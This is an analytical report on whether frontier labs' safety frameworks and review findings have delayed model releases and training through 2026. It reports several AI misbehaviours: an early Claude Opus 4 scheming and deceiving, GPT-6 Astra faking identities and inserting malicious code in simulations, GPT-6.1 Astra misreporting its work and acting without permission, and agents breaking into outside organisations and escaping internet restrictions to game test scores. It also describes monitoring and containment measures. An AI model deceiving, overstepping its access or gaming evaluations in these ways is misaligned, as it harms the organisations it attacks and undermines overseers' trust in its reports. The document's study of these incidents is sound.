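Google DeepMind weakened its rule in February 2025. Under its 2024 framework, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company "would" put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching the dangerous level unprotected. Under the new version, the response "may" include a hold. The company also wrote that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. So if a review found that a model had reached a dangerous level, Google DeepMind could keep training it without breaking any promise.

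Its rule on releases is firmer. An internal body must accept a written argument that the model is safe enough before the company makes it generally available. Later revisions extended the framework to manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted, however, that it is unclear which body could insist on a halt against executives' wishes.

Meta's framework of February 2025 used the plainest language of the four. At its High level, the company would not release a model until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. At its Critical level, it would stop development. But a model was Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes that Meta listed, such as the spread of a new biological weapon. If an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model, the commitment to stop would not apply. The threshold therefore included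 an exception for competition, and Meta did not need a separate one. Senior managers decided which level a model had reached.

| Lab | What the lab has promised to stop | Who decides | What lets it go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Development and release of a model that can automate AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if the case relies heavily on rivals | Losing its lead, or having a careless competitor |
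| OpenAI (2025) | Release at High, development at Critical | Executives, whom the board can reverse | Safeguards it judges adequate, or a rival's release without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Release until an internal body accepts the safety argument, and possibly development | Internal councils | A response that stops short of a hold, or inaction by other labs |
| Meta (2025) | Release at High, development at Critical | Senior managers | Lowering the risk to moderate, or similar help being available elsewhere |

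### Four weaker pledges

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost" and said the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3 of its framework, and Google DeepMind to reverse its own backsliding.

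The reviewers are not neutral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several panel members share its concerns. But anyone can check this finding against the companies' own texts, and the wording supports it for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The case against OpenAI is weaker. Its first framework already barred further development of a model that remained Critical after safeguards, and the 2025 version kept a halt at that level, so the main loosening is the exception for rivals. Meta's record is also mixed, since the reviewers credited its newer framework with more detail on how disasters might happen and with provisions on loss of control.

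The labs now prefer to talk about pausing together. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic advocated a pause on condition that several well-resourced labs "in multiple countries, agree to stop under the same conditions". OpenAI endorsed the option within days, and the head of Google DeepMind also said he would support a pause. The institute objects that none of them offered to pause first, and that they did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would judge. A safety review could supply evidence for a joint pause, but no finding about a single lab's model would trigger one.

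### Have companies kept their earlier promises?

The most systematic study covers an earlier and easier set of promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a rubric based on these commitments to grade 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, which was among the worst areas, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on it.

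The study scored companies on what they disclosed, so a zero is better evidence that outsiders can't check a promise than that the company broke it. The White House commitments also didn't say what a company must do if a review found a problem, so a company could score 100% without having promised to hold back a model.

Evidence on if-then commitments comes mostly from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best. In one area, the tests were not designed to ensure, as required, that a model that passed would still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective computing power.

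Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and they do seem small. In response, it extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were worse, and dropped the fixed sixfold margin, saying that nobody could calculate it reliably. Both reasons are respectable, and Anthropic also began to track gaps in its testing. But a company that relaxes its own standard after missing it will have a better record the following year without having done anything differently.

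Under the policy, Anthropic will also commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the main procedures. This review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could establish that the required people approved a risk report on time, but not that their decision was sound. The procedures can change between reviews if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic need not publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

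## Have review findings held back the release of models?

Safety findings have led labs to delay some releases and cancel at least one, but more often labs have changed what customers get at launch by adding filters, limiting risky features to vetted users, or selling a restricted version of a model that their own staff use more freely. The delays that outsiders can measure lasted weeks, and usually something else was also slowing the lab down.

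### Releases that outran the review

OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its flagship model, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported employees' complaints that the company had rushed its tests for catastrophic risk into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It published the model's system card on 8 August, 87 days after the release.

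A week is enough to run a fixed set of tests but probably too short to investigate a surprising result, especially if the testers believe the release date won't move. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk Medium, a level at which its rules allowed release, and a longer review might have reached the same verdict. But if the employees were right, the company made the review fit the launch date, so the review could hardly have delayed the release.

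OpenAI did delay one feature of the same model. It had planned to give a small group of paying customers a new voice mode in late June 2024, but postponed this for a month, partly to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content. Outsiders know about the delay because OpenAI had announced the earlier date. But OpenAI also said it was improving the user experience and preparing its systems for millions of users, so outsiders can't tell how much of the month was due to safety.

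Google DeepMind released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, on 16 April. Google defended this by saying that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Critics had no published findings to object to until three weeks after the launch, when an objection could no longer delay it, though the late card doesn't show that the testing was late.

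OpenAI now publishes the system card on launch day, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In 2026, the documents published after launch have tended to come from outside reviewers. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, but published its study of the model's unauthorised attacks on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. In November, METR published its review of the models Anthropic had in July. Outside reviewers need time to write up their work, and a lab may see the results early, but the public can't use results published after a release to argue against it.

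### Claude Opus 4 and its stronger protections

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The company added filters that check for requests for such help and tightened the security of the model's weights.

The finding did not apply to Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic launched on the same day with its standard protections. If the finding had delayed Opus 4 by months, Anthropic would probably have released Sonnet 4 first and started earning money from it. Anthropic may have held Sonnet 4 back for a joint launch, but a long hold would have been expensive. More likely, Anthropic had prepared the protections for Opus 4 in advance, so the finding made that model harder to misuse without delaying it much.

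Apollo Research found a more alarming problem in an early version of Opus 4, which schemed and deceived so often in tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in the system card, said that later training had largely fixed the problem, and released the finished model. Anthropic had already noticed related faults, so it might have retrained the model anyway. In both cases the lab fixed the problem in less time than its other preparations took, and nothing public suggests that the launch date moved.

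### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at hacking that the company chose not to sell it to the general public. Staff were using an early version by February 2026. In April Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In June it released Fable 5, which has safeguards against misuse, to ordinary customers.

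The pause rule in Anthropic's safety policy covers only models that can automate AI research, so it did not require this hold. The company chose to make a commercial sacrifice, and the most natural explanation is the one it gave. A chip shortage is a possible rival explanation, since a lab short of chips may be unable to serve a large model to everyone, whatever its testers find. If Anthropic would have needed until May to find enough chips, the hacking finding would explain only the last few weeks of the wait.

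Then, in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. The government acted for its own reason, so this interruption should not count as an effect of Anthropic's review.

In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The Mythos hold fits that description, but he named no model and gave no amount, so his statement doesn't show how much Anthropic lost by holding Mythos back. He was also arguing for laws that would slow every lab, and a record of sacrifice helps that argument. A commercial lead is hard to measure, because customers who would have bought Mythos in April might have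 gone to a rival for two months and come back, or stayed there.

Anthropic could keep using the model during the hold. Its engineers had it from February, while most customers could not buy it in any form until June. METR later found that unreleased models drove the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, so the hold could have reduced Anthropic's sales without slowing its research much.

By September the restricted version had become a regular part of Anthropic's range. On 1 September the company launched Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had picked, according to a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The post adds that every lab now had a model the public couldn't use. If a lab sells both versions on the same day, the review has changed who can use certain abilities without causing a measurable delay.

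### GPT-6 Astra's staged release

OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra and published more about the finding behind it. Its framework counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws across many systems, the ability OpenAI cited for Astra. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise a novel attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

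Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and, while taking it, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it found a way to go from an ordinary account on a hardened operating system to full control.

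OpenAI then strengthened its defences against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use them in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

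On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and planned to give a wider group of defenders access later.

The finding probably delayed the release. OpenAI had promised adequate safeguards for a Critical model, and the changes it made matched the danger it had found. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports that the company disclosed in August that it was slowing the release to add safety measures. Because OpenAI said this before the launch, it is better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards.

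OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, 27 days before the launch, so the finding delayed the release by at most that long. The delay it caused was probably shorter, because OpenAI was already rebuilding its security after the Hugging Face break-in, which had also interrupted some of Astra's training. For example, if OpenAI had planned to launch on 20 August and the work after the break-in would by itself have pushed the launch to 29 August, the finding would have caused five of the 14 days of delay.

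The restrictions on hacking features may last much longer than that, and OpenAI admits that they will keep some companies and agencies from legitimate work on their own defences. Its safety checks may also stop harmless tasks. When a check flags an action, a ChatGPT user may get the chance to review it, but a task that reaches Astra through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, ends.

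AISI's findings had no visible effect on the launch. Eastern Eye reports that, in unauthorised attacks during the institute's simulations, Astra made up identities to deceive software developers, posted comments from fake accounts and tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway because the action was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

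OpenAI included a section on AISI's alignment tests in the system card, so it knew of at least some of AISI's findings when it launched the model. It could reply that AISI had switched off the filters that protect the public product, but this reply does not cover OpenAI's own staff or the people and organisations it trusts with fewer restrictions.

In September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay may have been real, but outsiders would need to know the original release date and what the review found to judge it. Zuckerberg also had a reason to mention the delay, because he was arguing that labs could restrain themselves and implying that the industry did not need a joint slowdown.

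### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had launched 25 days earlier. It had planned to launch the new model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a big developer dropping a release over safety.

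Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to proceed without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

The second fault is closely related to what OpenAI was trying to improve. Developers complain of "laziness" when a model gives up at the first difficulty. Suppose a user asks a model to update a sales report, but the password for the sales database has expired. A lazy model stops. A persistent one might rebuild the figures from files the user has already shared, or it might find and use a colleague's password from an old email. Training that rewards only a finished report also rewards using the colleague's password. In a statement to CBS News, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope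 and avoiding laziness, and said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

Of all the cases, GPT-6.1 Astra gives the best evidence that a finding stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to launch it within weeks, and the faults it named are the kind that its tests look for. It also had a commercial reason to go ahead, because its annual developer conference, where it has launched models before, was the next day. OpenAI later sold a smaller model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses as a point of comparison. This suggests that the problem was specific to GPT-6.1 Astra.

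However, OpenAI cancelled the release during a bad week for the company. Days earlier it had halted some of its work because a model in training had got round its internet restrictions, and it had admitted that its agents had accessed American government websites. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI said the model in training was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The incident therefore can't have been the finding against GPT-6.1 Astra, but it may have made OpenAI less willing to launch a model with known faults. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. In a quieter month, OpenAI might have responded to the same test results by adding some filters and launching the model.

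OpenAI also lost fairly little by dropping the model. It gave up an update and some of the later training, but it kept the base model produced by pretraining, the most expensive part of its work. Engadget reports that OpenAI will use this base model for later versions of GPT-6, while it looks for the cause of the faults and rewards better behaviour in further reinforcement learning. OpenAI also still had new products to sell, because it had launched smaller GPT-6 models the week before, as Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

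OpenAI's statement covered only the public release. Jain told AFP, in *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), that OpenAI wants its models to be safe wherever it uses them, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships one to users. This implies a lower bar for internal use, which is defensible because the company can watch its own staff more closely. It also means a model unfit for release may still help build the next one. The training incident had led OpenAI to halt much of the internal use of its strongest models at the time. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have been out of use internally too, but because of the incident rather than the review.

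OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, in which AISI found serious problems with staying within scope, but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after finding similar problems itself. These decisions are hard to reconcile if OpenAI applies a fixed standard. One explanation is that it compares each model with the one before. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within scope, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra. Such a rule would stop models from getting worse, but it would let a lab release a new model with the same faults as the last one, even if the new model is more capable and could do more damage.

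### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1. If it had launched GPT-6.1 in October as planned, customers would have had an update 17 to 47 days sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra was probably better than GPT-6.1 would have been. OpenAI reports that it scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Its input and output prices were 20% lower.

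It is unclear whether cancelling GPT-6.1 delayed GPT-6.2. If OpenAI had always meant to launch GPT-6.2 in mid-November, the cancellation didn't delay it. If OpenAI moved people off GPT-6.2 to investigate GPT-6.1's faults, GPT-6.2 may have come out later than planned. A pause in training could also have caused any delay, since OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, according to Bloomberg (2026).

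On 18 November, the day after the launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back, and said that the new requirements were slowing its releases. That is plausible, and the cancellation supports it. But the company gave no schedule to measure the slowdown against, and it had released two versions of its flagship model in 75 days.

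The system card gives a mixed account of the new model's safety. The quotations in Mowshowitz's review compare it mainly with GPT-6 Astra.

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Hacking and AI research | More capable |
| Protection against copying by rivals who train on its answers | Stronger |
| Monitoring and containment inside OpenAI | Stronger |
| Most alignment tests, especially of long tasks | About the same |
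| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse, so OpenAI changed which risky requests it refuses |
| Reporting obstacles to the user | Worse |
| Awareness of being tested | More signs of it |
| Written reasoning as a way to catch misbehaviour | Worse in some tests |

The entry on reporting obstacles matters most for the comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI dropped that model partly because it misreported its work, then released a successor that was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The release shows that getting worse at honest reporting does not by itself disqualify a model. The two models' faults may differ in degree, as claiming to have run a test that was never run is worse than failing to mention a missing file. But OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so it has no public system card to compare with its successor's.

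OpenAI could argue that it was right to weigh the whole record. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, including those closest to ordinary use, and OpenAI had better monitoring to catch mistakes. Mowshowitz is less reassured by the similar scores because he expects tests to become more misleading and the stakes to rise as models improve. He therefore thinks an equal score means OpenAI is losing ground. The rise in test awareness supports his view.

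GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at its High level for AI self-improvement. Under the framework, a model at that level helps OpenAI as much as giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The rating required OpenAI to tighten security but gave it no reason to delay the release. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting that the model had reached this level. OpenAI also increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but he doubts that these steps would be enough when it mattered most.

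In its account of what could go wrong at this level, OpenAI describes how a model might corrupt the research that later decisions depend on, for example by altering test results or misleading researchers about experiments. The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's reports would do the most harm here. Suppose the model runs a safety test on the next system, a fifth of the test cases crash, and the model reports a pass without mentioning the crashes. Even without sabotage, the staff who decide on the next system would be relying on a test that was only four-fifths complete. OpenAI acknowledges that corrupted research could look ordinary and pass both automated checks and human review.

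OpenAI also reworded the card's section on self-improvement on launch day. By Mowshowitz's account, the section first described self-improvement as something that was coming, and then as something that might happen one day. This is minor compared with publishing a card three weeks late, but it shows that the company was still deciding how to describe the risk when it released the model.

Commercial pressure to launch was strong. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A second cancellation would therefore have been much more expensive than the first.

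### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's most recent delay is the easiest to check because the company gave its length and reason beforehand. On 30 November it announced a six-week hold to deal with security problems, which moves the next model's earliest release date to 11 January 2027. If the model comes out then without any visible improvement in security, outsiders will have grounds to suspect that Anthropic needed the time for something else.

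The announcement came about six weeks after METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices, but the timing alone does not show that they prompted it. Ordinary customers can still buy Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reports was level with GPT-6.2 Astra on a standard index of capability, so Anthropic may lose few sales from the delay. The effect on its research depends on whether Anthropic's own staff keep using the held model, as they did with Mythos.

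| Model | Finding | Who made it | What changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Medium risk, after about a week of tests | OpenAI | Nothing | No delay; card 87 days after release |
| GPT-4o's voice mode, June 2024 | Needed to refuse more harmful content | OpenAI | Later start for testers | About a month, partly for other reasons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None published at launch | Google DeepMind | Nothing | No delay; card 22 days after release |
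| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Might help with biological weapons | Anthropic | Stronger filters and security | No visible delay |
| Claude Opus 4, early version | Frequent deception | Apollo Research | More training before release | No visible delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Dangerous hacking ability | Anthropic | Selected users only | About two months until Fable 5; Mythos models remained restricted |
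| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards, with advanced hacking features kept for testers | At most 27 days; longer for the features |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised attacks in simulation | AISI | No visible change to the launch | No delay |
| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Meta | Later launch | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Worse at honesty and staying within scope | OpenAI | Release cancelled | For good; successor 50 days later |
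| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High for self-improvement, with some safety results worse | OpenAI | More monitoring and adjusted refusals | No known delay |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Security problems | Anthropic | Later launch | Six weeks, which Amodei can extend |

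## Have findings paused or delayed the training of new models?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both interrupted training since July 2026, but only one interruption clearly followed from a finding about what a model could do. Most of the others followed incidents in which models being tested attacked real organisations.

### The July incidents

In mid-July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had broken into three organisations. An error in tests run with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet. By October Anthropic was reporting that four models had reached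 real systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

METR and Redwood Research investigated why OpenAI's agents had behaved this way and reported on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that its main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Redwood also concluded that the agents were seeking a higher score and had no long-term scheme, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its own models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another.

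A model that attacks a company to score points is less frightening than one with a hidden plan, but its behaviour may be harder to remove, because the training that makes a model persistent can also reward shortcuts. Both companies blamed their reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks and earns rewards. This helps explain why the first pauses affected reinforcement learning and not pretraining, during which a model takes no actions.

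The table lists the main interruptions the two companies have disclosed. In each case, the company set its own conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them.

| Interruption | When | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Training of its latest models intended for release | Other research and products | Hardened training environments and wider monitoring |
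| OpenAI's work on Astra | From 7 August, with many jobs still paused on 18 August | Training and tests that fell short of its strictest security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Moving each job to a more secure environment |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | A run for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements in place |
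| Anthropic's riskier training and tests | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models and higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | Manual review or better monitoring |
| OpenAI's work with tools | From late September until shortly before 17 November | Training, tests and use of its most capable models with tools | Smaller models | Additional safeguards that OpenAI trusted |
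| Anthropic's next pretraining run | From November to January at the earliest | The start of pretraining | The rest of its research and development | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |

### OpenAI in August

OpenAI first stopped inference (running trained models) in its research clusters wherever a model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could resume. The two-week pause gave staff time to attack and repair their own training environments. The break-in clearly triggered these steps, which addressed the weaknesses it had exposed. METR and Redwood can't have prompted the pause, because it ended before they published.

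The restrictions on Astra are the best example of a finding that interrupted training. On 7 August OpenAI judged from preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it stopped Astra work that did not meet its strictest security standard. It also extended monitoring from Astra's reinforcement learning and testing to every use of the model with tools. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the incident alone doesn't explain why OpenAI singled it out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

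The break-in still mattered because OpenAI wrote the stricter standard after it. The same finding in June would have triggered weaker requirements. The standard also applied to all other hacking-related work, so some of Astra's training would have had to move to the new environments whatever the tests found.

OpenAI has promised to halt development of a Critical model until it has adequate safeguards, but the full halt never took effect for Astra. From 7 August OpenAI let some Astra training continue while it worked on those safeguards. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, by which time it considered the safeguards ready. One can see this as the rule working well, since the prospect of a halt gave OpenAI a reason to prepare early. But OpenAI also chose when to declare the model Critical, and a company that controls that date can usually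 finish its safeguards first.

The reason for the delay to the largest run is less clear. OpenAI cited the break-in, the evidence on Astra and rapid progress in its internal research, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. During the hold, it ran smaller training jobs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the largest run two days after METR and Redwood published their report. OpenAI had already commented on a draft, so it probably knew their conclusions, but it has not suggested that it needed their agreement.

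OpenAI also introduced a rule that can stop training without any announcement. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, automated monitors now check every token generated during reinforcement learning or tests with tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding worrying activity. If the alert suggests a serious security violation and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity". Nolan describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's wording leaves it to the staff.

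OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The investigation was cheap by OpenAI's standards. Experts told Fortune that its computing had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The monitoring may cost more, because it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the inference it checks. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI would have to do about a sixth less of that inference, equivalent to stopping it for two months a year. The real loss is probably smaller, because OpenAI can buy more chips and not all training consists of inference. Even so, permanent monitoring could delay training more than a two-week pause would.

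### Anthropic's pause, disclosed afterwards

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by then, after a pause of several weeks in the riskier environments. That pause must therefore have begun before 19 August.

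Anthropic could reply that it had meant a pause prompted by models becoming more capable, whereas it had paused because of incidents. The two statements would then be compatible, but anyone who relied on the first would have misunderstood what was happening inside the company.

The trigger was partly an incident and partly a review. Anthropic learned of the three break-ins by searching its own test records, and without that search it might have kept training as before. But the search found harm that had already happened. Anthropic was also worried about security before the July disclosures, and had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April.

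Axios also reports that Anthropic assigned some pretraining researchers to security work and that its product teams paused new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. This condition is clearer than most in the table, but it applied to staff rather than training runs.

Some people in the industry credited the pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. The letter may have encouraged the companies to publicise what they were doing, but it can't explain OpenAI's first halts, which came immediately after the break-in. The employees were also responding to the wave of incidents.

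### OpenAI stops again in September

OpenAI has paused training in response to incidents involving its agents. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

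This pause was broader than the one in August because it also covered the use of finished models. An AI agent needs tools to run experiments or edit code, so OpenAI's researchers probably lost much of the help they had been getting from their best models. If the pause in training also covered only training "with tool-use", as seems likely, pretraining could have continued.

OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. On 17 November Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The pause therefore lasted at most about eight weeks.

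The September failure came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI has not said that the same run failed. But its August requirements already included stronger controls to separate risky work from the internet, and in September an agent got past its restrictions anyway. OpenAI then took the simpler step of removing the internet connection. It could have done this in August, though that would have made some training tasks impossible. An outside reviewer might have made the same mistake, but nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the August restart.

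### Anthropic delays its next pretraining run

Anthropic's latest delay is the only one in the table that affects pretraining. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January".

Anthropic had not begun to train the model it delayed, though some of the coverage left this unclear. Johnson's headline announced a six-week delay "for latest frontier model", which could suggest that the company was holding back a finished product. Even if pretraining starts on 11 January, the model won't be released then, because pretraining takes weeks or months and is followed by further training and tests. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of some new models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

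When the essay appeared, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | "For more than a month" | "At least six weeks" |
| Reason | To protect the model's weights and Anthropic's intellectual property from theft | Mainly to improve the security of the weights and "the quality of its alignment" |
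| Link to incidents | Connects the test incidents to other pauses | Not due to any incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred |
| What it means for the company | A risk that safety measures could slow its progress and its revenue | A way to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety" |

The two documents' statements about the length of the delay and about the incidents are compatible. The prospectus described the escapes during tests but connected them to Anthropic's halt of hacking tests and risky training environments. The main difference is that the essay adds alignment to the reasons for the delay. Anthropic may have widened its plans during November, or each document may have emphasised what its readers cared about. Investors want to know that rivals can't steal a company's product. Theft of the weights is also a safety problem, but a delay that only protected trade secrets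 would be weaker evidence of Anthropic's concern for safety.

In the prospectus, Anthropic was also less willing to promise slower development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only if the industry did. Five weeks later, under the heading "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei described a delay that Anthropic was making alone.

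Neither document attributes the delay to an outside review. METR had been working with Anthropic's internal data since mid-August, so it may have raised concerns privately, but it did not publish its findings on how fast Anthropic was developing until 5 November, after the prospectus. The pause rule in Anthropic's safety policy did not require the delay either, since the company had not declared that it had a model able to automate AI research. An internal search may have influenced the decision by showing the company that it was not ready to protect a more valuable model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The public evidence suggests that a general worry about security, rather than a particular finding, led to the delay.

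### What Anthropic is doing with the time

The delay applies only to pretraining, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out, so Anthropic can keep improving its existing models. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for their later training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the delay would have little effect on it. Labs do overlap work on their models in this way, and no public evidence rules the suggestion out.

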